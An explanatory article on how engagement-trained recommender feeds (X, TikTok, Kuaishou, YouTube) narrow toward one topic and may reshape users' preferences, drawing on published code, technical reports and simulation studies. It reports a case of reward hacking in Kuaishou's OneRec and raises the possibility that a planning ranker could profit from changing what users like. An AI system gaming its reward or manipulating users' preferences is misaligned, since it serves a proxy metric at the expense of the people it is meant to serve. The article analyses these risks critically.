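# Feeds that learn from engagement: how they narrow to one topic, and what repetition does to the user

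## What has to be judged when a feed keeps showing one topic

A recommender system, or ranker, is software that chooses which items a person sees on a website or app, and in what order; most users call it "the algorithm". Social media, video apps, news sites and online shops all use one because each holds far more items than anyone could look through. Most rankers learn from engagement, the record of what users watch, like, comment on, click, buy or come back for. Because a ranker learns from reactions to items it picked itself, people have long worried that it will show a person more and more of one topic, and that the repetition will change what the person likes or how they feel. Studies of these effects have produced conflicting results, partly because they do not all measure the same thing.

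Take one user of a short-video app. One evening she comes across three fitness videos and watches each to the end. The next day fitness fills twelve of the first twenty places in her feed, where on an ordinary day it filled one or two, and she watches most of the twelve. (The numbers are only for illustration.)

Her feed has changed, and the ranker's estimate of her, the set of numbers it uses to predict how she will react to a given video, almost certainly has too. Neither is enough to establish whether her own preference, meaning how much she likes fitness videos, has changed.

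*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019), a theoretical study from DeepMind, gives each of these quantities its own symbol. At step t, the ranker uses its internal model θₜ to pick the items aₜ. The user has an interest μₜ(a) in each item a, which is large and positive if she likes it and negative if she does not, and her feedback cₜ depends on that interest. The ranker then uses aₜ and cₜ to update its model to θₜ₊₁, as in ordinary machine learning. The user's interest may also change, to a μₜ₊₁ that depends on μₜ, aₜ and cₜ, since seeing and clicking things can alter what a person wants to see next. A platform records what it showed and how she reacted, and its engineers can inspect the model, but nobody can observe μₜ directly.

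When a feed shows a user more fitness videos and she watches more of them, her activity log is consistent with at least three explanations. She may have liked fitness all along, and the ranker, which had hardly shown her any, has now detected that. She may have been indifferent until repeated exposure gave her a taste for it. Or she may watch without liking the videos, because they are short, start automatically and show other people's bodies, which are hard to look away from, and later regret staying up.

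| Story | Ranker's estimate of her interest | Share of fitness in the feed | Her own preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ranker found a real interest | Rises | Rises | High from the start |
| The ranker created the interest | Rises | Rises | Low at first, then rises |
| She watches without liking it | Rises | Rises | Low throughout, or falling |

The stories differ only in the last column, which the log doesn't record. In practice they can also overlap. A person can start with a real interest and tire of it, since liking often rises with the first repetitions and falls with later ones, while habit keeps the watch time up.

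What needs fixing, if anything, depends on why the user keeps watching the topic. If the ranker found an interest she already had, its estimate is right, though the feed may still crowd out everything else. If she watches without liking what she sees, the estimate is wrong, and better signals might correct it. The case is harder to judge if the feed created the interest, because the estimate was wrong a week ago but is correct today, and she would now truthfully say in a survey that she likes her feed.

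### From millions of posts to one feed

The code that X (2026), formerly Twitter, has published for its "For You" feed shows the usual steps. The system first gathers recent posts from accounts the user follows, plus posts from the rest of the platform that a neural network matches to the user's past engagement. It then removes duplicates, posts by blocked or muted accounts, and posts the user has already seen. For each remaining post, another neural network estimates the probability of fifteen reactions, from a like or a reply to a block or a report. The system scores each post by a weighted sum of these probabilities, sorts the posts by score and keeps the top ones.

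The filter removes posts the fitness viewer has already seen, so the topic can repeat but individual posts can't. The network scores each post independently of the other candidates, so a twelfth fitness post doesn't score lower because eleven others scored well. A later step marks down repeated authors, but X lists no such step for repeated topics, so twelve fitness videos from twelve different trainers would not be marked down.

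Other platforms work somewhat differently. *Exploration of Reinforcement Learning in Generative Recommendation Models* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard industrial pipeline as retrieval, then ranking, and sometimes re-ranking, which can adjust the whole list for diversity. Retrieval is a separate stage largely because scoring models are too slow to run on an entire catalogue (Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues, 2026, *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval*). If retrieval returns nothing on a topic, the later stages cannot add it to the feed. Newer "generative" rankers merge the stages into a single model that takes in the user's history and generates a short code for the next item, much as a chatbot generates the next word.

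All of these systems learn from implicit and explicit signals. Implicit signals are reactions the ranker infers from behaviour, such as watch time or a skip. Explicit signals are reactions the user states, such as a like or a tap on "Not interested". Papers classify some signals differently, so each paper's definitions are worth checking. *A Survey on Reinforcement Learning for Recommender Systems* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2021) counts a purchase as explicit, and *RecoMind* (Ben Ayed, Singh and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Pinterest, even counts leaving the app as explicit.

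The choice of signals lets a feed count watching without liking as interest. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (OneRec Team, 2025) describes a ranker for Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company with 400 million daily users. The ranker compares the time a user spends on each video with the time they spent on earlier videos of similar length. Videos in the top quarter by that measure count as successes. Only an explicit response such as "dislike" counts as a failure, and the training leaves out everything else. A fitness video that a user finished, regretted and did not bother to dislike would quite likely count as a success.

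### Reinforcement learning and plain retraining

Reinforcement learning is machine learning in which a system learns from the consequences of its own actions. In a feed, the state is the information the ranker has at a given moment, usually the user's recent items and reactions. The action is the item it shows next. The reward is a number that stands for the reaction, say 1 for a finished video and 0 for a skip, and the policy is the rule that picks an action in each state. Exploration means showing items whose reward is uncertain in order to learn from the reaction. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) reports, for example, that YouTube has tried partly random choices on 5 percent of traffic for this purpose.

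In the textbook form that Lin and colleagues give, the ranker tries to maximise the discounted return:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward from the next reaction, r₂ the reward from the one after that, and so on, and the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0 the ranker is short-sighted and counts only the next reaction. As γ approaches 1 it becomes a planning ranker. Suppose a fourth fitness video would earn 1 now but bore the viewer so much that the next item earns 0, while a cooking video would earn 0.6 now and 0.8 on the next item. A short-sighted ranker shows the fitness video. A ranker with γ = 0.9 shows the cooking video, because its total is 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.32, compared with 1 for the fitness video.

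Lin and colleagues identify trial and error and delayed reward as the two features that distinguish reinforcement learning. Few large feeds have both. Ben Ayed and colleagues write that large platforms commonly train models to predict users' immediate reactions, and that reinforcement learning is still rarely used in live systems. X's published ranker, for example, predicts reactions to single posts.

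Several feeds use reinforcement learning without clearly optimising for long-term value. OneRec served a quarter of Kuaishou's traffic by August 2025, but its reward comes mainly from watch time on individual videos, and the OneRec Team list direct optimisation of long-term value as future work. Matveev and colleagues argue that OneRec's training aligns the ranker with a reward model and does not optimise long-term reward itself. The Chinese retailer JD also uses reinforcement learning to tune its homepage feed, and it put the tuned model, *GenRec* (2026), fully into production after a month-long test.

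The feeds that do look further ahead tend to do so in one part of the system, or in a trial:

- On YouTube, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System*, built a reinforcement learner whose reward, by Rawat's account, reached 4 to 10 hours ahead. It only nominated candidates. A separate model still put the page together.
- Kuaishou tested a ranker for the long-run value of each pairing of user and author on a fifth of its short-video users in late 2024. Average watch time rose by 0.131 percent and weekly retention by 0.021 percent, according to *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025).
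- Pinterest's home feed is an in-between case. Its engineers added rewards for signs of deeper interest, such as downloads and screenshots, and weekly active users rose by 0.1 percent in the test that *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes.

The distinction matters less for the loop itself, because a ranker can form one without foresight. Chen and colleagues point out that the logs contain reactions only to items that earlier versions of the ranker chose. If twelve of the twenty videos a viewer sees in a day are about fitness, her log gains twelve reactions to fitness and perhaps none to gardening. However the engineers train the next version, it will have more data on fitness. On a system like X's, the loop can continue even without retraining, because her engagement history is one of the network's inputs and every video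 she finishes changes it.

Matveev and colleagues explain that one-step methods assume the situation at each step does not depend on the ranker's earlier choices. That is false for a feed, and a short-sighted ranker can change a user by accident. A ranker that plans ahead drops this assumption, so if a video changes the user in a way that raises later rewards, that gain can count in the video's favour.

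### Filter bubble, echo chamber, rabbit hole

Public discussion of these feeds uses a few popular terms. The writer and activist Eli Pariser introduced "filter bubble" in 2011 for the separate "universe of information" that personalisation creates around each person. An "echo chamber" is a setting in which people meet mostly opinions like their own and become more sure of them. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularised the term. A "rabbit hole" is a run of recommendations that leads a viewer further and further into one kind of content. The image comes from Lewis Carroll's *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, and commentators on YouTube popularised it in the late 2010s.

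Authors have since used the terms in different ways. *Modeling Rabbit-Holes on YouTube* (2023) notes that neither "filter bubble" nor "rabbit hole" has a precise meaning. Pariser insisted that each person is alone in the bubble, while more recent work uses the term for social effects, such as a path to conspiracy theories. *Understanding the Information Cocoon* (2025), a paper on news recommendation, credits the term's use in recommender systems to Nguyen and colleagues, not to Pariser, and links it to group polarisation. Jiang and colleagues instead define the terms more simply. For them, a filter bubble is only the ranker's selection of limited content, and an echo chamber is any strengthening or weakening of a person's interest, political or not, through repeated exposure.

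The trouble probably arose because the terms began in arguments about politics and public life, and researchers who wanted to test them had to choose what to measure. Some measured the contents of the feed and others measured the user's beliefs or interests, so one team can report a filter bubble and another report none even when they agree on the facts. The plainer terms "narrowing" and "preference change" avoid this confusion. Narrowing means that one topic takes up a growing share of the feed, or that the feed shows fewer topics over time. Preference change means a change in what the person likes, not in the ranker's estimate of it.

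### The questions, in order

An investigator judging the fitness viewer's case does best to examine the ranker first and the viewer's mood late in the process. A rise in watch time, for example, is hard to interpret without knowing which reactions the ranker counts.

1. What is the ranker's reward? Which reactions count for or against an item, and how far ahead does the reward reach?
2. By what steps could three finished videos turn into twelve places in twenty, and would the narrowing stop there?
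3. Would the ranker earn more reward if her preference changed, and could its training exploit that?
4. What does repetition usually do to liking, and do her own records look more like growing interest or like satiation, the loss of enjoyment that usually recovers after a break?
5. Has her feed in fact narrowed, and compared with what?
6. How much of the narrowing comes from the ranker, and how much from her own searches, follows and choices?
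7. If the topic is a product, has a purchase already ended the need for it?
8. Has the feed affected her mood, sleep or health, or did she turn to it because she already felt bad?
9. Which change to the loop would help her, and what result would show that it had worked?

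## Finding out what the ranker is rewarded for

In most feeds the reward is a formula that people at the company wrote and keep adjusting. An investigator needs to know which reactions the formula includes, how much each one counts, and how the platform changes the scores afterwards. X has published its code, and Kuaishou's engineers describe their rewards in technical reports. Much of what outsiders know about TikTok's formula comes from a leak.

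### One score from many predictions

In December 2021 Ben Smith of *The New York Times* reported on "TikTok Algo 101", an internal document in which TikTok's engineers explained the feed to non-technical staff. It gave this formula for a video's score:

score = P(like) × V(like) + P(comment) × V(comment) + E(playtime) × V(playtime) + P(play) × V(play)

P is the predicted probability that this user will react in that way, E is the user's predicted watch time, and V is the weight the company gives the reaction. Like X's ranker, TikTok's multiplies each prediction by its weight and adds the products. The engineers called the formula highly simplified, and TikTok may have changed it in the five years since.

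Suppose the fitness viewer's app is choosing between two videos. One is a stretching routine she would probably like. The other shows a trainer insulting people who skip workouts, and she would watch it in irritation and perhaps write an angry comment. The weights and predictions here are invented.

| Reaction | Weight | Stretching routine | Insulting trainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 30% → 0.30 | 2% → 0.02 |
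| Comment | 5 | 1% → 0.05 | 12% → 0.60 |
| Seconds watched | 0.05 | 20 → 1.00 | 35 → 1.75 |
| "Not interested" | −20 | 0.5% → −0.10 | 3% → −0.60 |
| Score | | 1.25 | 1.77 |

The insulting video ranks higher, although she is fifteen times as likely to like the other one. The ranker scores an angry comment the same as a grateful one and counts the extra fifteen seconds of watching in full. To reverse the order, the company would have to roughly double the penalty for "Not interested", to about −41.

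### X's weights, and how people misread them

When X released its code in January 2026, four of the fifteen reactions it predicted were unwelcome: "not interested", block, mute and report. These carry negative weights, as PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* explains, so a post sinks if the ranker expects them. X has updated the code since. A later version makes about sixty predictions for each post, according to JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an undated analysis of the code. Its weights include these:

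| Predicted reaction | Weight |
|---|---|
| Sharing by copying the link | 20 |
| Reply | 5 |
| Repost | 1 |
| Like | 0.5 |
| Each second spent on the post | 0.004 |
| Blocking the author | −31.2 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 |
| Muting the author | −58.8 |
| Report | −234 |

JOPR points out that X multiplies each weight by the probability that a particular viewer will react that way, and the formula doesn't count the likes or reports a post has already received. Some users were therefore wrong to divide 234 by 0.5 and conclude that one report cancels 468 likes. Reports are so rare that their weight has to be very large to affect the score at all.

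For the same reason, a tiny weight can matter a lot. If the ranker predicts that someone will spend 20 seconds on a post and has a 2 percent chance of liking it, the time adds 0.08 to the score and the like adds 0.01. Comparing only the weights would suggest that time hardly counts on X. These predictions are invented, and the real contributions depend on how X scales them.

Negative weights have a weakness too, because they do little for a user who puts up with what she is shown. If the fitness viewer never taps "Not interested", the ranker will probably predict a near-zero chance that she will, and multiplying that chance by −43.2 barely lowers a post's score.

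X also adjusts the scores after adding them up. An author's second post keeps 62.5 percent of its score and the third 43.75 percent, and posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow keep 75 percent. As a form of exploration, X can also raise one little-seen post by a small account to around fifteenth place. The later code includes a step missing from the list of stages X published with it. Among roughly the top 150 posts, this step balances score against variety by penalising posts that resemble one another. Twelve fitness videos from twelve trainers could therefore now count against each other, if X's similarity measure treats them as alike.

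Any such table goes out of date. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* examined the formula Twitter published in 2023, which also gave predicted negative feedback a high weight. The article noted that platforms change their weights often and that Twitter had already changed its file once since the release, so an investigator should record the date of the code along with the numbers. Since May 2026, researchers have also been able to run a ranker themselves, because xAI's *X algorithm* (2026) includes a pre-trained model and a script that runs retrieval and ranking together. A researcher could give it two invented histories that differ only in a few fitness videos and compare the results, though the feed X actually runs may differ from the released model.

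### Whether the company wants a narrow feed

In TikTok's document, the engineers warned that a user who likes one kind of video will soon get bored and close the app if it keeps pushing that kind. They wrote that a run of similar videos is worth less than the sum of the scores the formula gives each one. Their suggested remedies included adding a negative term to the formula for a tag the user had already seen that day, and a "forced recommendation", which puts something new into the feed even if the formula would not have chosen it.

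This is good evidence against the idea that platforms want to keep each user on one topic. According to the document, TikTok was aiming for retention and time spent, and a bored user who leaves reduces both. But the basic formula scores one video at a time. As long as the predictions for fitness stay high, a ranker that follows the formula will tend to show more fitness videos until her reactions weaken, and by then she may have closed the app. The company's interest in variety affects the feed only if engineers add a penalty or a forced recommendation, or train a planning ranker whose return falls when she leaves early. Such a ranker might also increase its return by changing what she likes.

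The warning also covers only one kind of bad outcome, a feed that bores the viewer. If she keeps watching fitness videos until two in the morning without enjoying them, retention and time spent are both high. TikTok's engineers had much less commercial reason to fix that problem than to fix boredom.

### Learning from an older ranker's logs

In a weighted sum, people choose the weights and the ranker learns only to predict. A reinforcement learner adjusts its policy directly, to collect more reward. The YouTube system that Chen and colleagues described in 2019 used a method called REINFORCE, which dates from the early 1990s. The policy π gives every video a probability in the user's current state x. The system shows a video a, records the return R that follows, and then changes the policy's parameters θ in the direction

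R × ∇ log π(a | x)

The second factor is the direction in which to move the parameters to make that video more likely. Multiplying it by R makes the move larger when the return is higher, so over many users, videos that lead to high returns become more likely.

The method assumes that the policy in training also chose the videos, but on a large platform engineers usually train on logs from an older ranker, which chose videos differently. Say the older ranker showed the fitness viewer 90 fitness videos, with an average reward of 0.5, and 10 gardening videos, with an average reward of 0.8. The log then contains 45 points of reward from fitness and 8 from gardening. Training on those totals would push the new policy towards fitness, although she likes gardening better.

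The correction is to multiply each logged reward by the probability of that choice under the new policy, divided by its probability under the old one. For a new policy that shows the two topics equally often, each fitness reward is multiplied by 0.5 / 0.9 = 0.56 and each gardening reward by 0.5 / 0.1 = 5. The totals become 25 for fitness and 40 for gardening, which are the expected rewards if the new policy showed 50 videos of each.

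Without this step, a reinforcement learner reproduces the older ranker's narrowness as if it were the user's taste. Even with it, the gardening estimate rests on ten videos, each counted five times, so one lucky reaction can distort it. If the older ranker never showed gardening, there are no reactions to reweight. The platform may also lack the old probabilities and need to estimate them with another model.

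The exact correction for a whole session multiplies the ratios of all its steps, and the product can become very large. Chen and colleagues kept only one ratio per step, which makes training steadier but biased. In offline estimates on a public music dataset, Matveev and colleagues found that keeping several ratios gave a higher expected reward per session than keeping one.

YouTube shows a list of videos at a time, so Chen and colleagues added a second factor, K(1 − π)ᴷ⁻¹, where K is the length of the list and π is the video's current probability. For a list of sixteen, the factor is about 14 when a video has a 1 percent probability and close to zero when it has 50 percent. Once a video is almost certain to appear in the list, training stops raising its probability, which leaves room for other videos. This spreads the probability over more videos but doesn't prevent all sixteen from being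 about fitness.

### Kuaishou's two rewards

A second model grades the choices of OneRec, Kuaishou's generative ranker. The *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) says that hand-set weights are imprecise, ignore differences between users and make goals conflict. Kuaishou's engineers instead trained a neural network on clicks, likes, watching and other reactions together to give each pairing of user and video a single number, the P-Score. The engineers still choose how much each reaction counts in that training, so the score still reflects the company's judgment about what matters, but an outsider can no longer read that judgment from a table of weights.

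For training, OneRec generates 512 candidate videos for each of a small sample of users, and the reward model gives each video a P-Score. The system subtracts the group's average score and divides by the spread. Videos that score above the average become more likely in future, and those below it less likely. Because each video is compared only with the other candidates, a cooking video that the viewer would have enjoyed can still become less likely if most of the 512 are fitness videos with high scores.

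Kuaishou tested OneRec on 5 percent of its traffic for a week. By itself, the model kept users in the app about as long as the older system did. When the reward model also picked the final videos from OneRec's candidates, time in the app rose by 0.54 percent on Kuaishou and 1.24 percent on Kuaishou Lite, a second version of the app. The company regards a change of 0.1 percent as statistically significant.

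Other tests compared different rewards. In one, the engineers rewarded only the predicted chance that a user would view the video. OneRec then kept users in the app 1.49 percent longer than the older system did, up from 1.11 percent without reinforcement learning. But users watched 15.06 percent fewer videos than under the older system, compared with 12.75 percent fewer without reinforcement learning. The engineers cautioned that longer watching of this kind need not mean better recommendations. With the P-Score as the reward, time in the app and the number of videos watched both rose slightly.

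The *OneRec Technical Report* describes a case of "slight reward hacking", in which a system increases its measured reward without achieving what the reward is meant to represent. One change to the training raised the predicted viewing rate by 5.61 percent, while time in the app went only from 1.51 to 1.56 percent above the older system. The report attributes the problem to a poorly defined reward.

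Engineers can also use the reward to limit what the ranker shows. OneRec tended to show more clips from "viral content farms", accounts that recycle other people's videos. The engineers set a target share for these clips and cut the clips' P-Score whenever their share went above it. Exposure to the clips fell by 9.59 percent, and watch time held steady. A platform could try the same method to limit the share of a single topic in a person's feed.

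For OneRec-V2, the engineers replaced the reward model's scores with real watch time, compared with the user's own past viewing. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* argues that this avoids reward hacking because the ranker has no reward model to exploit. Using real watch time does remove the errors of a model that predicts it, but the ranker can still exploit the difference between what users watch and what they want, by showing videos that people watch against their better judgment.

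The choice of reward changed the feed predictably. On Kuaishou's main app, a version of OneRec-V2 trained with the reward model raised comments by 15.5 percent over the first OneRec. A version trained on watch time raised them by only 0.9 percent, but its users spent slightly more time in the app. The full system, which used only the watch-time reward, kept users in the two apps 0.467 and 0.741 percent longer than its predecessor.

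A smaller test gives more reason to worry about narrowing. Kuaishou's engineers normally sent OneRec-V2 only part of the test group's requests. When they sent it every request from a separate 1 percent of traffic, likes on the main app rose by 15 percent, but views of new videos with little history fell by 44.7 percent and "cluster density" rose by 11.7 percent. The term suggests that recommendations bunched more closely around similar videos, though the figure doesn't show whether this happened within individual feeds or across the whole platform. The engineers called the trend concerning.

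Other designers weight the signals differently. In Matveev and colleagues' 2026 music ranker, a like earns a reward of 1 and a track played to the end earns 0.1, so a song that someone finishes without liking earns an eleventh as much as one they like and finish. The ranker also counts rewards from later in the session, with a discount factor of 0.9. Its results come from logged data and simulated reactions, so nobody yet knows how listeners would respond.

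### How far reactions differ from what people say they want

Economists call preferences inferred from behaviour "revealed preferences" and those that people report "stated preferences". *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) presents a mathematical model of a platform that wants to make users happy but can see only what they do. Its users are inconsistent because an impulsive side often decides whether to keep watching, while a reflective side decides whether the time was well spent. In the model, users can have long sessions and get very little from them. A platform can also keep raising engagement with successive changes until a user suddenly quits altogether. Whether more engagement makes people happier depends on how the content changed. For example, making fitness videos more useful might raise watch time as much as making them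 more gripping.

The model shows that good intentions are not enough, but it does not measure the size of the gap on a real platform. Milli and colleagues (2025) measured it on Twitter in February 2023, in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. For each of 806 American users, they collected the first ten tweets the ranker would have shown and the ten latest from accounts the user followed. Participants rated the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see more like them.

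Users slightly preferred the tweets chosen by the engagement-based ranker to those in the chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the chronological ones. Of the political tweets the ranker chose, 62 percent expressed anger, compared with 52 percent in the chronological feed. The participants were younger and more Democratic than the American public, and ten tweets are too few to show much about how a feed develops over months.

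*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) found a larger gap when it asked about values instead of individual posts. The study surveyed 715 American users of X on nineteen basic values, such as tradition, caring and protecting nature. A browser extension collected their feeds in September and October 2024, and a language model labelled the values each post expressed. The researchers then compared the order of each person's values with the order in which the ranker favoured them. A correlation of 1 means perfect agreement and −1 means exact opposition.

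Posts from the accounts users followed agreed fairly well with the users' values (0.302), but the ranker's choices among those posts did not (−0.150). The figure for the ranker's choices was −0.229 for Democrats and −0.041 for Republicans, though the Republican figure was slightly positive in a repeat of the study.

Epstein and colleagues think replies may explain the difference. The posts people liked and reposted matched their values, but the posts they replied to matched much less well, and for Democrats the correlation was slightly negative. Twitter's 2023 code weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. If people reply to posts that annoy them, the ranker will learn to show them more such posts, which will lead to more replies.

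This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is still thin. About 65 of the 961 recorded reactions (6.8 percent) were replies, and the researchers did not vary the weight on replies. They say the mechanism still needs a causal test. Popular accounts make stronger claims. The researchers' own article, republished by Stuff, calls the weight on replies "the smoking gun". Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports that people engage more with content they disagree with, which is not what the study found for likes and reposts.

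The best support for the explanation comes from X. Nikita Bier, the company's former head of product, said in response to the study in August 2026 that the reply predictor had been the largest source of "ragebait", posts designed to provoke anger. Bier said that in July X had given replies a "15x boost" for friends' posts, and that ragebait had fallen by an order of magnitude. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) reports his statement, which came without data. The later code contains a smaller boost than "15x" suggests. It adds 15 to the usual reply weight of 5 when two people follow each other, which quadruples the weight.

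Ranking by what people say they want would change the feed considerably. In two experiments with 141 and 250 people, *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) found that feeds ranked by users' chosen values matched those values and differed substantially from engagement-driven feeds. But ranking by stated preferences can also narrow a feed. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked tweets by participants' stated preferences, anger and partisanship fell, the latter almost entirely because tweets from the other political side disappeared. Each person's pool held only about twenty tweets, so it may have included few civil ones from that side.

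## Tracing how the loop narrows a feed

A feed can narrow even if the user's tastes never change. Suppose the fitness viewer always finishes 60 percent of the fitness videos she sees and 80 percent of the gardening videos. A simple ranker estimates both figures from its log and shows whichever topic has the higher estimate. It has shown her three fitness videos, which she finished, and two gardening videos, which she happened to skip. Its estimates are 100 percent for fitness and 0 for gardening, so it shows fitness. As more reactions come in, the fitness estimate falls to about 60 percent, its correct value. The gardening estimate stays at 0 because the ranker shows no more gardening videos and so collects no reactions that could correct it.

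A ranker that overrates a topic will show it and get the data to correct its mistake, but if it underrates a topic, it may never show it enough to correct the error. The viewer would skip two gardening videos in a row only one time in 25. But a platform has many topics, and if she liked fifty of them as much as gardening, she would probably skip both trial videos on about two of them.

Real rankers reduce this problem by exploring, and by guessing her interest in gardening from users who resemble her. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) used a simulation to study a side effect of this guessing in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*. They gave 100 simulated users fixed preferences and added ten new items at every step. Each user then chose one item based on its place in the list and a fairly accurate estimate of how much they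 would like it. A user picked the tenth item over the first only if they expected to like it more than six times as much.

Four of the rankers used popularity, item attributes, social ties or patterns across users. For comparison, a fifth recommended items at random and a sixth had access to everyone's true preferences. To measure how alike users became, Chaney and colleagues paired each user with the most similar other user, according to the ranker. They then divided the number of items both had chosen by the number at least one of them had chosen. Two users with 50 items each and 25 in common would score 25/75, or 0.33.

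When the rankers trained only once, users became slightly more alike, then returned to the level of similarity the ideal ranker produced. All four rankers kept making users more alike than the ideal ranker did when they were retrained at every step, and users didn't like their choices correspondingly more. The users who benefited least tended to be those who had become most like their nearest neighbour. In a preliminary trial, reweighting the logged data made users less alike and better off. This is similar to how YouTube corrects for an older ranker's choices.

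In *T-RECS*, Lucherini, Winecoff and colleagues (2021) rebuilt the simulation from its published description and ran each ranker 400 times in each training mode. Their numbers differed from the original results, but they also found that repeated retraining made users much more alike than a single round of training did.

Chaney and colleagues conclude that users end up with a narrower range of items, but their measure doesn't quite show that, since two people could watch the same videos and each still watch a great variety. Their simulation is better evidence that a ranker that keeps learning from the results of its own recommendations can misdirect people whose tastes are stable.

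### When a click strengthens interest

The loop becomes stronger if her tastes can change. Jiang and colleagues simulated a version of their model in which her interest μₜ(a) in an item rises by a small amount δ(a) when she clicks on it and falls by the same amount when she ignores it.

They call her interest degenerate if it moves away from its starting point without limit. There are two grades:

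- Weak degeneracy: lim sup ‖μₜ − μ₀‖ = ∞. Her interests will at some time pass any distance from the start that one cares to name, but they may come back in between.
- Strong degeneracy: lim ‖μₜ − μ₀‖ = ∞. Her interests pass any such distance and eventually stay beyond it.

The double bars mean the distance between two sets of interests, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Both results hold "almost surely", meaning with probability 1.

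Two theorems give sufficient conditions for a user's interest in an item to become degenerate when the ranker shows that item over and over. The first requires a threshold level of interest above which each showing has some chance of raising her interest and below which each has some chance of lowering it. If these chances also vary smoothly enough, her interest is weakly degenerate. This condition is very mild. Even an interest that rose or fell at the toss of a coin would meet it, although such an interest has no overall direction and keeps returning to where it began.

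The second theorem adds two requirements. No single step may exceed a fixed size, and the average step must push extreme interest further out, upward by more than some fixed amount when interest is high enough and downward by more than that amount when it is low enough. Interest then goes to plus or minus infinity. This result matches the popular worry about feeds, and it depends on the outward push.

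A linear example, without any randomness, shows the speed. Let each showing change interest by the rule

μₜ₊₁ = (1 + k)μₜ + b

With k = 0.05 and b = 0, interest grows by 5 percent per showing. An interest of 0.2 becomes 0.2 × 1.05⁵⁰, or about 2.3, after 50 showings. Jiang and colleagues convert interest into the probability of a click with the function 1/(1 + e^−μ), so the probability rises from 0.55 to 0.91. A second topic that starts only slightly lower, at −0.2, falls to −2.3 after 50 showings, and its click probability drops from 0.45 to 0.09.

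If k lies between −2 and 0, interest instead settles at −b/k. The last column below uses k = −0.05 and b = 0.02, so interest settles at 0.4.

| Showings | Interest starts at 0.2 and grows 5% | Interest starts at −0.2 and grows 5% | Interest starts at 0.2 and settles at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55% chance of a click | 45% | 55% |
| 10 | 58% | 42% | 57% |
| 25 | 66% | 34% | 59% |
| 50 | 91% | 9% | 60% |

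A ranker that follows clicks would be unlikely to show her the second topic fifty times. It would drop the topic early, and her dislike would stay mild. So on a live feed, a topic is more likely to disappear because the ranker dropped it early than because she came to hate it.

### Accuracy, exploration and new items

Jiang and colleagues also simulated a user with 100 items, five of which the ranker showed at each step. They ran 5,000 steps and averaged 30 runs. Interests started at random between −1 and 1. The five rankers, from the fastest to degenerate to the slowest, were:

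1. The "optimal oracle", which knows how strongly each item's interest responds to a click and shows the five most responsive.
2. The "oracle", which knows her current interests exactly and shows the five highest.
3. Thompson sampling, which draws a plausible click rate for each item at random, based on the reactions so far, and shows the items with the highest draws.
4. UCB, or upper confidence bound, which tries every new item first and gives a bonus to items it has rarely shown.
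5. A ranker that picks at random.

With every ranker except the random one, the feed and the user's strongest interests quickly narrowed to the five items that clicks reinforced most.

An accurate ranker speeds up the process because it shows the items she is most likely to click, and in this model each click makes the next more likely. An inaccurate ranker sometimes shows her other items. Better predictions therefore bring on the damage sooner, although engineers normally treat them as an improvement.

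When Jiang and colleagues made the oracle explore by adding a little random noise to its scores, the user's interests degenerated faster. Without noise, the oracle tends to keep showing the items she liked best at the start, even if her interest in others would grow more quickly. Noise occasionally leads it to show her one of those others, she clicks, and the oracle then keeps showing it. With more noise, the oracle spread its recommendations over more items, and her interests degenerated more slowly. Even the random ranker made its user's interests degenerate in the end, because it kept showing every item.

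A larger fixed pool of items slowed the rankers that had to learn, because they needed longer to explore it, but it gave the two oracles faster-growing items to choose from. If new items keep arriving at least in proportion to time, a ranker can limit how often it shows each one, so that no interest gets the endless repetition that the theorems require for degeneration. Growth alone stopped degeneration under the random ranker, UCB and, at the fastest growth tested, Thompson sampling, but only slowed it under the oracles.

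This remedy is weaker than it sounds for a video app. Nobody watches one video 5,000 times, so the model's "items" make most sense as topics, as Jiang and colleagues allow. Thousands of new fitness videos a day add no new topics, so if she is interested in fitness in general, she needs videos on new subjects.

The simulation drew the amounts δ(a) from a range of −0.01 to 0.01, so for about half the items, a click lowered interest and ignoring the item raised it. Interest in such an item drifts back towards zero, and the second theorem doesn't cover it, although the paper applies the theorem to every item. The rankers that learned from clicks ended up showing items from the other half. A feed may therefore narrow even if clicks raise a person's interest in only a few of its many topics.

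### Facebook's model of amplified preferences

In Jiang's model, watching one fitness video has no effect on a user's interest in another. In *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems* (2021), Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues at Harvard and Facebook criticise this assumption because most rankers generalise from one item to similar ones. Their model describes each item by a list of features x and the user by a list of weights u. An item's score s is the sum of its features, each multiplied by the matching weight, so a reaction to one video changes the scores of all videos like it.

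The ranker shows each item with a probability proportional to e^(βs), where s is the item's score and β sets how strongly the ranker favours high scores. If two videos score 1 and 0, the first appears 62 percent of the time when β is 0.5 and 88 percent of the time when β is 2.

Meanwhile, the user's preferences drift. She likes an item somewhat more than the ranker predicts if its score is positive, and somewhat less if it is negative. The drift is strongest for moderate scores and fades for extreme ones, where her opinion is already firm. When the ranker's estimate turns out too low, it raises the estimate, and her liking then rises above the new one. Kalimeris and colleagues prove that, if the items' features are varied enough, the process stops changing only when u is zero, meaning she has no preferences at all. From any other start, the length of u grows at every step.

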